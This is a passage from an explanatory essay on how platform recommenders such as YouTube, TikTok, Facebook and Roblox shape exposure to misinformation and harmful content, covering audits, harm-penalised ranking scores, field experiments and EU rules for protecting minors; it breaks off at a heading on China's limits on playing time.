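Browsing data can't separate the viewer's taste from the recommender's influence. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to do so with matched accounts. They took 125 viewing histories of real Americans from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos of a history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One then watched the real user's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules, choosing the top video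 in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the home page. The researchers calculated

user preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the copy's videos

On average, users' own paths were more partisan than the recommendations for all three rules, and the difference was largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the home page.

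An earlier study led by Hosseinmardi, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), followed the browsing of 309,813 Americans over four years. It also found little evidence that YouTube drives people to more radical political content. Both studies measured the politics of the content rather than whether it was false.

The matched accounts are good evidence that YouTube doesn't push passive viewers towards the extreme, but weaker evidence that recommendations don't matter to committed viewers. Many of the real user's 60 videos may be ones that YouTube recommended and he picked. If a sidebar offers 29 moderate videos and one false cure, an account choosing at random will usually get something harmless, while the man with the cancer diet will pick the cure every time. The calculation attributes the difference to his preference, although he found the video through the sidebar.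 The method also starts with an existing viewing history, so it can't show whether earlier recommendations helped to form his taste, as they can in the feedback-loop models.

### How the results fit together

Studies disagree partly because some measure what a particular kind of user is shown and others measure what the average user is shown. Suppose 1% of users have watched a lot of anti-vaccine videos, and 13% of their recommendations promote vaccine misinformation, as in Tomlein and colleagues' audit. Suppose also that the share is 0.1% for everyone else and that all users get the same number of recommendations. The average is then 0.23%, which looks negligible, yet the 1% receive 57% of the false recommendations. Researchers using a scripted account with that viewing history would find the 13%, while researchers surveying volunteers would find something close to the average.

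*8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combines 151 audits from 33 studies. Of these audits, 67 were about misinformation and the rest were about risks such as political extremism and content unsuitable for children. On average, 10.1% of recommendations were potentially harmful. The median was 5.9%, as a few audits with very high shares raised the average. Because auditors often deliberately look for harmful content, these figures don't mean that a tenth of what people see is harmful.

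Hilbert and colleagues found that 10.5% of recommendations were harmful after a harmful starting point, compared with 3.3% after a good one. This comparison excludes four audits, all from one study, that started from children's channels on YouTube and often ended up at videos not meant for children. With them included, the starting point made no significant difference. Excluding them may give a fairer picture of what adults are shown, but it removes some of the most worrying evidence about children.

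### Recent audits of TikTok, YouTube Shorts and X

TikTok seems to recommend some kinds of misinformation quite differently from political content. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. In the main comparison, each account searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of a topic, then used the feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to determine whether the account watched and liked it or skipped it.

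Eight accounts per topic saw these totals, counting videos on either side:

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only two videos about vaccines in the whole period. Accounts that started with flat-earth believers' videos were shown more of them, but this effect faded after about five days. Vaccines and American politics had similarly popular hashtags, so Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone can't explain the gap. TikTok may be limiting topics that attract misinformation.

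This is less reassuring because the accounts also watched and liked every cooking video they came across. That gave the recommender an easy, popular alternative, and cooking gradually took over their feeds. The audit did not include an account that behaved like a frightened patient who skips everything except cancer videos, leaving the recommender no such alternative.

Users whose feeds contain no misinformation can still find it through search. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer misinformation in TikTok's search, found that the results depend on how a user words the query. Somebody who already half believes in a natural cure is likely to word her search to match that belief, so she may get worse results than somebody who doesn't.

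*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used real people's accounts to audit YouTube for misinformation about American elections. Searches mostly returned videos that debunked the false claims, but following the "up next" recommendations from a false video led to a few more false ones.

Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, found that chains of recommended Shorts drifted away from their starting topic, and that results differed between politically sensitive and general topics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit in which the ranked feed on Twitter (now X) had a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. Neither result shows which users are shown false information.

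### Low averages and vulnerable people

Long before these audits, *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reported that 1% of the voters studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews such research and argues that average exposure is low and that the danger lies in a small fringe who are strongly motivated to seek false and inflammatory content. It calls for holding platforms accountable for what this fringe sees. Nyhan also worked on the study with Chen, and his co-author Duncan Watts worked on the one with Hosseinmardi, so the review is not wholly independent of those studies.

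Health information shows a similar pattern, but the group at risk is older adults. *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* (University of Utah, 2026) describes a study led by Ben Lyons that tracked more than 1,000 American adults online for four weeks. Only 13% visited any website with low-credibility health information, and these visits made up 3% of health browsing. The 10% of participants who visited these sites most made more than three-quarters of the visits, mostly because so few people visited them at all. If the 13% had all visited equally often, the top 10% would still have made 77% of the visits.

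Visitors to low-credibility health sites were disproportionately older, and people who already believed false health claims were more likely to visit them, according to HealthDay's *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age* (2026). Visitors mostly arrived directly or from other low-credibility sites, and the researchers saw little sign that Google or Facebook had sent them. On YouTube, where recommendations matter more, older adults in the study watched less than younger ones, but a larger share of what they watched came from low-credibility sources.

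A platform that reports only averages can improve them without helping the people most at risk. In the vaccine example above, removing every false recommendation shown to the 99% would cut the average by 43% but change nothing for the heavily exposed 1%. Reducing exposure may also matter most for this group, because a single false cure is easy to forget, but seeing a hundred may lead someone to think that doctors are hiding something.

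### People who look for falsehood

If a woman watches a cookery video and YouTube leads her to a false cancer cure, the platform is clearly partly responsible. Its responsibility is less clear when a man searches for the cure by name, subscribes to three channels that promote it and ignores everything else. He is an adult, and a company that overrode his choices would be deciding what he ought to think and would sometimes be wrong about the medicine.

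But he watches the videos because he wants to get well and believes them, not because he wants false information. A feed that gives him more of what he clicks on may therefore defeat his purpose in clicking. This argument is weaker for someone who enjoys flat-earth videos and has nothing at stake in whether they are true. It is stronger for a parent deciding about a child's vaccines, because the child bears the risk and hasn't chosen anything.

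It can also be hard to tell whether users sought out false information or were led to it. Chen and colleagues count a subscription as the user's choice even if a recommendation prompted it, and a person may search out of fear after a diagnosis rather than from a settled belief. A platform can respect the man's right to look for the cure by leaving the video where he can find it, but that right doesn't mean the platform should put ten more on his home page the next morning.

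## Changing what the ranking rewards

A platform can keep the false cure off the man's home page without deleting it by changing the ranking score. A more responsible version would add what users say they value and subtract predicted harm:

score = engagement and revenue + a × stated value − b × predicted harm

A platform could define stated value as the chance that a user would call a video worth her time if asked. It could define harm as the chance that she will regret playing a game, or that a health claim is false.

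The harm term can reverse the order of the two games from the earlier example. The platform scored each game as minutes + 30 × dollars, so A got 20.6 and B got 22. Suppose it now asks some players the next day whether they regret playing, and their answers suggest a 2% chance of regret for A and 10% for B. If it subtracts 30 × P(regret), the scores are:

A = 20 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 20.0

B = 16 + 6 − 3 = 19.0

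At a weight of 30, one certain regret counts as much as 30 minutes of play, and any weight above 17.5 would rank A first. Staff have to choose this weight, just as they choose the one on revenue.

The penalty still doesn't protect the girl the system expects to spend 50 cents in B. For her, B scores 16 + 15 − 3 = 28 and A still scores 20. A would come first only if her predicted chance of regret in B exceeded 37%. In any weighted sum, enough engagement or money can outweigh the harm, which is also why Facebook failed to hold down its most popular posts by halving their scores. Some items therefore need a strict rule that removes them before scoring. Scam adverts and videos telling cancer patients to refuse treatment are obvious candidates.

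Scoring items one at a time also misses harm that builds up. Someone with an eating disorder may be unharmed by one diet video but harmed by a feed full of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) mentions a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to cut "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and is the best public account of what firms have tried.

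Firms usually add such terms one problem at a time. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps: staff notice and name a problem, build a detector for it, and use the detector to adjust the ranking. To detect clickbait, engineers first used simple measures, such as how long readers stayed on a page after clicking. Later they trained classifiers on headlines people had labelled as clickbait, and these worked better.

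### Buttons and surveys

A "Not interested" button is the simplest way to learn what users don't want, but few people press it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use any ranking control. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

Few users register dislikes, but a platform can use the dislikes it does get to predict what other users would dislike. When Facebook used such predictions in its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. But the people who press such buttons aren't typical users, and some press them to bury their opponents' posts.

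Surveys of randomly chosen users avoid much of this problem. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings, and the ranking moderately boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

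This is good evidence that a firm can listen to users without losing engagement. It is weaker evidence that this reduces harm, since violations of Meta's content rules fell by only 0.34%. Asking users whether content matches their interests may not filter out misinformation, because the man with the cancer diet would presumably say that a false cure matches his very well.

In 2020 Facebook began ranking political content partly by how users were predicted to answer a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Cunningham and colleagues report that survey answers depend heavily on wording, such as whether users are asked if they like a post or if the post is good for the world. The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounted for about 4% of the variation.

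*Retentive Relevance* (2025) tests a forward-looking survey question and reports that the answers predicted whether users came back the next day better than engagement or other surveys did. That makes the question attractive to firms, but coming back doesn't show that a user benefited, since a child may return just to protect a daily streak. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the dating app Hinge asks users whether they met and how the date went, which is closer to what they came for.

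### Waiting longer for the result

Some improvements to ranking look like failures at first. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

Facebook ran the reverse experiment by removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users viewed about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active than other users, so judging the change after a month would have favored the worse ranking.

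*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 specialists, proposes that platforms run "holdout" experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would have to publish the results and let independent auditors check them. They would also disclose their ranking weights, the data they use and the targets they set for the teams that design recommenders. Users would get a choice of recommenders, at least one of which would serve their long-term value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* defines this value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which is close to user welfare.

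*Better Feeds* rejects chronological feeds as the standard remedy because they reward accounts that post constantly. Its strongest proposal is probably on staff targets. Outsiders learn little from published ranking weights without the trained model, as X's releases showed, but they can learn a lot about what a team will build from a target such as more viewing time this quarter.

A long experiment still has to measure the right outcome. Return visits are easy to count, but ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group. A large platform can manage this, but a small one may not be able to include that many users. In 2018, after Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", it asked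 100,000 people about their well-being and still found no difference from a group that had kept the old ranking for six months.

### Approval from opposed groups

A platform can also favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, an approach called bridging-based ranking. Suppose 30% of left-wing viewers and 2% of right-wing viewers like one post, while 12% and 10% like another. With equal numbers of viewers on each side, the first post has the higher overall like rate, 16% to 11%. The second ranks higher if the platform compares each post's lower figure, 10% to 2%.

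An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality. Twitter used the same idea to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading tweets. Its researchers found that notes supported by different sides were more helpful and better at correcting false beliefs.

Bridging works best against false claims that appeal to only one political side. The claim that honey raises testosterone may please left-wing and right-wing viewers equally, so bridging would do nothing to stop it. An accurate report that embarrasses one party could also rank low because that party's supporters dislike it.

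### Finding the false posts

To subtract the harm of misinformation from a post's ranking score, the platform has to know which posts are probably false. Suppose it has a million posts, 1% of which are false, and a detector that catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The detector flags 9,000 false posts and 49,500 true ones, so only about 15% of the flagged posts are false.

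Deleting everything flagged would therefore be a disaster for the people who wrote the 49,500 true posts. Checking them all by hand at two minutes each would take 1,950 hours. The platform has several better options:

- It can use the probability in the score. If a post that is certainly false would lose 10 points, a flagged post should lose about 1.5.
- It can set a stricter threshold. If the detector then catches 60% of false posts but wrongly flags only 0.1% of true ones, about 86% of flagged posts are false, though 4,000 false posts get through.
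- It can use the detector only where falsehood is common. If 25% of posts on a topic are false, as in Science Feedback's TikTok sample, about 86% of the posts that the original detector flags are false.
- It can send human checkers the flagged posts that are about to reach the most people.

Demoting unreliable publishers takes less work than checking each article, because one publisher's record covers thousands of articles. Facebook, for example, has judged publishers by fact-checkers' labels and by how much traffic their websites get from outside Facebook. But new sites have no record, and a dishonest publisher can keep starting new ones.

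In 2021, Facebook stopped giving political posts a higher ranking for being likely to attract comments or shares. This change did not require Facebook to judge whether the posts were true. At least two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently from other content. Under a rule like Facebook's, a post promoting a false cure would no longer gain from provoking arguments, and an accurate post about cancer would lose little if most people just read it.

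### Recommending a true story on the same subject

If a platform only removes the false stories a reader wants, they may look for them elsewhere. Rec4Mit, a recommender from Macquarie University in Sydney, tries to offer the reader a true story on the same subject. Molloy (2022), in *New system uses AI to beat fake news*, explains that the system separates the information in each article into the event it covers and the signs that the article is false. It uses a reader's history to predict which event will interest them next, then recommends a true article about that event.

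Its creators reported that it beat nine other methods. *Generate What You Can Trust* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable comparison, even though Shoujin Wang worked on both systems. The table shows the share of the top five recommendations that were credible. SASRec is an ordinary recommender, and CreGR is Cai and colleagues' new one, shown here in its stricter version.

| Test data | SASRec | Rec4Mit | CreGR |
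|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact news | 90.6% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| GossipCop news | 87.4% | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| Mental-health videos | 88.4% | 86.4% | 95.8% |

Rec4Mit barely beat SASRec on PolitiFact and did worse on health videos. Another ordinary model beat both on PolitiFact. CreGR did much better, with little loss of accuracy. It represents each item as a short code, learns different codes for credible and false items, and gives less weight to the part of the code that tends to carry false details.

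Both systems need people to label items as true or false. The PolitiFact data has only 616 items, all labelled, so a simple filter could have removed every false one. Cai and colleagues object that the model behind a filter still tends to favour false items, and that publishers can learn to evade the filter. They also tested a milder version of CreGR after mislabelling 15% of the false items as true, and 97.8% of its top five PolitiFact recommendations were still credible. But by a rough calculation, filtering an ordinary model's recommendations with the same faulty labels would also have made about 98% of them credible. It is therefore still unproven that building truth into the model works better than filtering.

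### Re-ranking with language models

Language models can judge posts without thousands of labelled examples. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) gave a model two items at a time and asked which was more harmful. The more harmful item got a point, but if both were harmless, neither did. After comparing every pair, the system put the items with the fewest points first.

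They tested this on simulated lists of 20 YouTube videos, scoring the order of each list from 0 (worst) to 1 (safest possible). The score rose from about 0.87 to 0.95 when 10% of the videos were harmful, and from about 0.49 to 0.74 when half were. The method beat two widely used commercial classifiers on these lists, although one of the three language models they tried, Llama 2, did worse than OpenAI's moderation tool.

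No real users took part, and the system used descriptions of the videos rather than the videos themselves. The method also needs 380 comparisons to rank a list of 20, because it compares each of the 190 pairs in both orders. A platform could reduce this work by scoring each post once and reusing the score for every user. The models are now very old, so newer ones would probably judge better.

A field experiment on X shows that this kind of re-ranking can affect real people (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). The researchers recruited American users in the summer of 2024 and published the results in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political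 violence. Posts with at least four of these kinds made up 10.6% of the average feed.

After three days with a normal feed, some participants saw far fewer hostile posts for a week and others saw more. The 1,256 who finished rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, ratings were 2.11 points warmer among those who saw fewer hostile posts and 2.48 points colder among those who saw more. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but the difference did not last until the survey after the experiment.

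Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but the calmer feed may still reduce it. Participants liked 4.15% of posts in the calmer feed and 4.96% in the control feed, a drop of about a sixth. The experiment was too small to tell whether that drop was due to chance, and a drop of that size would matter a great deal to a platform.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A much larger trial began as a contest. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) offered $60,000 in prizes for better ranking algorithms and estimated that testing each one would cost about $50,000. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers tested three winners and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 American participants used a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024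 presidential election.

One algorithm ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second did the same and also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

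Across all five algorithms, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other fell by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. Only two algorithms had significant effects individually. The one that also lowered insults reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044.

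Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, so X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping these participants on the site. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The algorithm that ranked insults lower is the most promising of the five because it reduced hostility without making experiences significantly worse.

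The result on hostility is fairly fragile. Only three of the ten planned main outcomes changed significantly, and the change in hostility passed the usual threshold less clearly than the changes in experience and time on X. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so most people's phone feeds stayed the same. But a platform that changed everyone's ranking might get a larger effect, because politicians and other creators would have a reason to post differently.

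Neither field experiment tried to reduce false information, and the added news did not make people better informed. No comparable public trial has tested a regret penalty on games.

### What safer ranking costs

How much a platform loses depends on the change. Switching to a chronological feed in 2020 cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Most of the narrower changes led to far smaller losses. YouTube temporarily lost 0.5% of watch time, Facebook lost no engagement when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and Meta gained engagement from its survey. Roblox's new ranking, however, reduced spending per hour. These figures probably understate the losses from safer ranking, since firms like to publish their successes.

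A firm should accept the cost voluntarily if the harm would otherwise drive away enough customers. In the example, ranking A above B costs the platform 18 cents per play and prevents 8 regrets per 100 plays. The platform breaks even if each regret would have cost it $2.25 in later revenue (0.18 ÷ 0.08). An adult who feels cheated may well quit, costing the platform more than that. But if a child regrets her spending and still comes back the next day, the platform loses nothing by ranking B first.

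Advertisers, app stores and the threat of regulation can also make it costly for companies to harm users. But even when a safer ranking would pay off, its designers may have reasons to reject it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that firms often tie employees' performance targets to engagement, and that most platforms run no holdout experiments longer than a business quarter. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's viewing time has little reason to wait two years for users to become more loyal.

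### Paternalism, political bias and gaming

A company that subtracts harm from its ranking score will sometimes show people less of what they would choose. In a 2022 paper on human values, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that infers that a user has an eating disorder should override her wish to see dieting videos. The inference is itself an intrusion, since she may not want a video app to guess at her illness.

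The objection is weaker when the penalty is based on users' own regret, because the platform is then using their judgement instead of its own. The platform can collect that judgement by showing users a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it matches their goals. A prediction of regret can still be wrong for a particular person, so an adult should be able to switch the penalty off. The switch has to change the ranking, because users can feel more satisfied even when a control does nothing.

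A penalty for false claims is harder to defend in this way, because it depends on somebody else's view of what is true. Detectors can also be biased. Stray and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that toxicity classifiers mislabel some comments in racially biased ways. They also warn that firms tend to fix the problems their designers notice, according to the designers' own moral views.

Whether a detector wrongly flags true posts equally often for both parties, with people from both parties checking the labels, is a better test of political bias than whether it demotes equal numbers of posts from each. If 6% of one party's posts are false and 3% of the other's, even a perfect detector will flag the first party's posts at twice the rate. Demoting posts instead of deleting them also limits the damage from mistakes. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News that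 the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship.

Finally, people will try to manipulate any new score. Users already report posts strategically to hurt opponents, so some platforms cap the effect of reports or give less weight to users who abuse them. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because a creator can't choose who answers. Still, a game maker could hand out prizes at the end of each session to put players in a good mood for the survey, which is one reason to ask about regret the next day.

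Changing the measure a platform ranks by can create a new problem. When platforms switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by time spent, they made clickbait less profitable but may have encouraged compulsive use. A platform that ranks by predicted regret should therefore judge the results partly by a measure it doesn't rank by, such as how many players later set limits on their own spending.

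## Limits and defaults for children

An adult who dislikes a regret penalty should be able to switch it off, but a nine-year-old with the same switch would probably use it to get back the games the penalty had moved down. A child's account therefore needs stricter rules than an adult's about what the platform may recommend, which actions may count in the ranking, and when recommendations should stop.

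The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) cover all of this in detail. The Commission issued them in July under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Article 28 of the DSA also requires smaller platforms, except the smallest firms, to keep users under 18 safe. The guidelines are voluntary, and following them doesn't guarantee that a platform complies with the law, but the Commission uses them to check compliance, according to its *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025). Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) explains that the proposed EU KIDS Act would make parts of the guidelines binding and would also cover online games.

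### Finding out who is a child

The Commission rejects asking users their age as inaccurate and too easy to evade, since a ten-year-old only has to type an earlier year of birth. Roblox (2026) still relies on this method for users who haven't completed an age check. Those who say they are 5 to 8 get a "Roblox Kids" account, and those who give a higher age get "Roblox Select", which is meant for 9- to 15-year-olds. Neither group can chat, and full accounts, which are for users aged 16 and over, require an age check. A seven-year-old who claims to be 30 therefore gains much less than she would on a platform that relied only on the age she gave.

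Other platforms estimate age from behaviour. In the United States, YouTube predicts whether users are over 18 from their searches, the kinds of videos they watch and the age of their account, according to YouTube's *Kids & Teens*. Meta's software looks for mentions of birthdays and school grades, and examines photos and videos for clues such as height and bone structure, according to Meta's *Strengthening Teen Accounts with New Safety Updates on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Meta says this isn't facial recognition because the software doesn't identify the person, but it still involves analysing everyone's pictures to find the children.

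The Commission describes an imaginary platform that has a minimum age of 13 and estimates users' ages with an error of up to two years, and concludes that this is not accurate enough. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, a child who has just turned 12 gets in a quarter of the time, when the estimate is at least a year too high. If she can try again and each error is independent, her chance of getting in within three tries is 58%. Requiring an estimated age of 15 would keep out everyone under 13 but also reject three-quarters of those who have just turned 14.

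Identity documents are more accurate, but collecting them can expose users to data breaches. *The EU KIDS Act Could Put Young Gamers' Privacy at Risk* (Levinzon, 2026) describes a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord, which Discord disclosed in October 2025. The breach may have exposed photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted for appeals about age. Levinzon has an interest in the subject because he co-founded a company that sells privacy software. The Commission wants platforms to offer appeals about age, so following its advice could create the same risk.

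The EU is developing an app that avoids most of this problem. It proves to a website that the user is at least 18 and reveals nothing else, and the issuer of the proof doesn't learn where it is used. That could keep children out of a gambling site. But the app can prove younger ages only in countries that support this, so it often won't distinguish an eight-year-old from a twelve-year-old. A platform could instead give everyone the children's settings until they prove they are adults. Children would then need no documents, though adults would have the inconvenience of proving their age.

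### What the platform may recommend

A restricted catalogue removes items before ranking starts. Roblox (2026) allows games with its two mildest content ratings in Kids accounts and adds a third, "Moderate", in Select accounts. Game makers must verify their identity. Roblox watches how users aged 16 and over play a new game, and checks their reports, before offering it to younger users. It excludes social hangouts, free-form drawing and games about sensitive issues. Later in 2026 it planned to start moving to the age ratings used for other digital games.

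None of the published criteria mentions loot boxes, daily streaks or how much players spend, so a racing game with a daily chance-based item could pass if it contains nothing violent or frightening. Testing on older players may also miss the problem, because a 17-year-old can ignore an offer that a nine-year-old finds irresistible.

Film-style ratings also don't consider whether somebody can stop watching, because a film ends after about two hours. Meta's default setting for teenagers takes its standards from *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) and aims to show them roughly what they would see in a film suitable for their age.

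The Commission goes further on games, saying that platforms should not expose minors to paid loot boxes or other gambling-like features, and that any in-game purchases should be priced in the national currency. It also suggests that some children may be too young to buy anything. According to its *Protecting teens online*, TikTok already bars teenagers from sending virtual gifts or buying from its shop.

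YouTube tries to promote good material as well as exclude bad. YouTube Kids, its app for children aged 12 and under, lets parents choose a category for the child's age or approve every video. For teenagers, YouTube promotes videos that fit a set of quality principles, and names Khan Academy and CrashCourse as examples. This is close to what Stray and colleagues ask for, since YouTube has to decide what teenagers should get out of videos. YouTube doesn't say how much weight it gives a video's quality relative to its predicted viewing time.

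### Which signals may count

Where children can still buy things, the platform can at least leave their spending out of the ranking score. In the earlier example, game A would then rank above game B even for the girl the platform expected to spend 50 cents in B. The platform would also have to remove spending from retrieval and from the training loss.

This wouldn't fix the racing game with the daily item, which also brings players back on 20 days instead of 10. Roblox could limit the days it counts, as it already limits the minutes. If it counted at most three days a week, the game with the daily item would get 12 days over four weeks. The game without it would keep its 10, as long as its players spread them evenly across the weeks.

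The Commission wants platforms to give priority to what minors say explicitly, such as the topics they choose, their answers to surveys, and requests to see less of something. It says platforms should use viewing time and clicks only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests, and should not use a child's behaviour on other services at all. All eight signals Roblox publishes are recorded behaviour, so a platform that followed this advice would need a very different list. Instagram lets teenagers choose topics they want to see more of, but that alone doesn't show how much their choices affect the ranking.

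A nine-year-old's stated preferences are weak evidence of what is good for her, but they are harder to exploit than her playing time. If she picks "racing games" as a preference, a daily reward can't make her pick it twenty times. The guidelines' advice to prioritise accuracy, along with diversity, inclusivity and fairness, is less helpful, because a home page full of compulsive games can accurately predict what a child will play.

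The Commission also wants children's complaints to have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on their recommendations, and wants platforms to let children reset their feeds permanently. The Roblox player who complained about "brainrot" games asked for much the same thing.

Platforms should also explain each recommendation in language a child can understand. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Briteller*, built a tool to teach middle-school pupils how recommendation works. It shows a user and an item as sets of numbers. In the augmented-reality version, pupils can change the numbers, and beams of light show how well the item fits the user. This is a simple version of the matching that retrieval does. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues for designing recommenders with the people they affect, and the Commission likewise wants platforms to consult minors when testing their recommenders.

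Such work could help a twelve-year-old see why a game is on her home page. It may do less to help her stop playing, because the adults in the phone experiment predicted their own use quite accurately and still used their phones more than they wanted to.

### Limits on repeated themes

Some videos that are harmless to watch once may be harmful when teenagers watch many like them. Since 2024 YouTube has spread out videos that compare body types or show intimidation, so that teenagers don't see one after another. In 2025 it extended this to videos about get-rich-quick schemes, cheating and pranks that hurt other people, and to videos that encourage teenagers to be cruel, according to *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* (Beser and Graham, 2025). The Commission asks for similar limits on content about topics such as dieting and unrealistic beauty standards.

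How well a limit on recommendations works depends on whether the platform caps the share of the feed or the number of videos. If body-comparison videos can fill at most 5% of a feed, a girl who watches 20 short videos a day could see one, while a girl who watches 400 could see 20. A limit on the share therefore protects the heaviest viewers least, and a weekly maximum would serve them better. YouTube doesn't say which kind of limit it uses. The themes it has named don't include false health claims, although its other rules may cover some of those.

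### When recommendations should stop

The Commission wants platforms to turn off autoplay, streaks and notifications by default for minors, and to keep notifications off during the hours when children of that age sleep. It also wants them to avoid endless scrolling, artificial urgency and rewards for repeated actions. Small changes like these could greatly reduce unwanted viewing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user whose impulses keep her watching after 90% of videos sees an average of nine she doesn't want. If turning off autoplay cut that to 80%, she would see an average of four.

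The large video and social platforms have all introduced time settings for teenagers:

| Platform | Default for daytime use | Default at night |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Full-screen reminder to take a break every 60 minutes | Full-screen bedtime reminder between 10pm and 6am |
| Instagram | Reminder to close the app after 60 minutes in a day | Muted notifications and a reminder to close the app between 10pm and 7am |
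| TikTok | 60-minute daily limit | No notifications after 9pm (ages 13–15) or 10pm (16–17); calming music interrupts the feed after 10pm for under-16s |

Most of these settings prompt the teenager to stop but leave the recommender running. TikTok (2025) says its second night-time prompt is harder to dismiss, but the teenager can still keep watching. According to TikTok's guide for parents, teenagers can also opt out of the 60-minute limit, and the app prompts those who then pass 100 minutes to set their own. The clearest case in which the recommendations stop is on YouTube, where parents can turn off the feed of short videos by setting its time limit to zero.

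### Parental controls

Parents who link their Roblox account to a child's can block particular games and change chat settings until the child turns 16. They can limit screen time and spending only until the child turns 13, even though the child can remain in a children's account for three more years. DeCamp and Daly found that buying loot boxes is common at 13 and 14, which makes 13 an odd age to remove the spending limit.

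Instagram, by contrast, starts teenagers aged 13 to 15 on the stricter settings and requires a parent's permission to loosen them, so the protection stays in place if a parent does nothing. The best argument for this approach is that users tend not to change default settings, as the Commission notes. If a tool saved 30 minutes a day but only one family in ten set it up, it would save an average of three minutes across all children. A default that saved five minutes and stayed on for nine children in ten would save an average of four and a half, and it would also reach children whose parents have no time to study the settings.

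Platforms publish little about how many families use these tools. Beser and Graham write that "more families" are using YouTube's supervised accounts for teenagers, but give no number.

### What happened when China limited playing time

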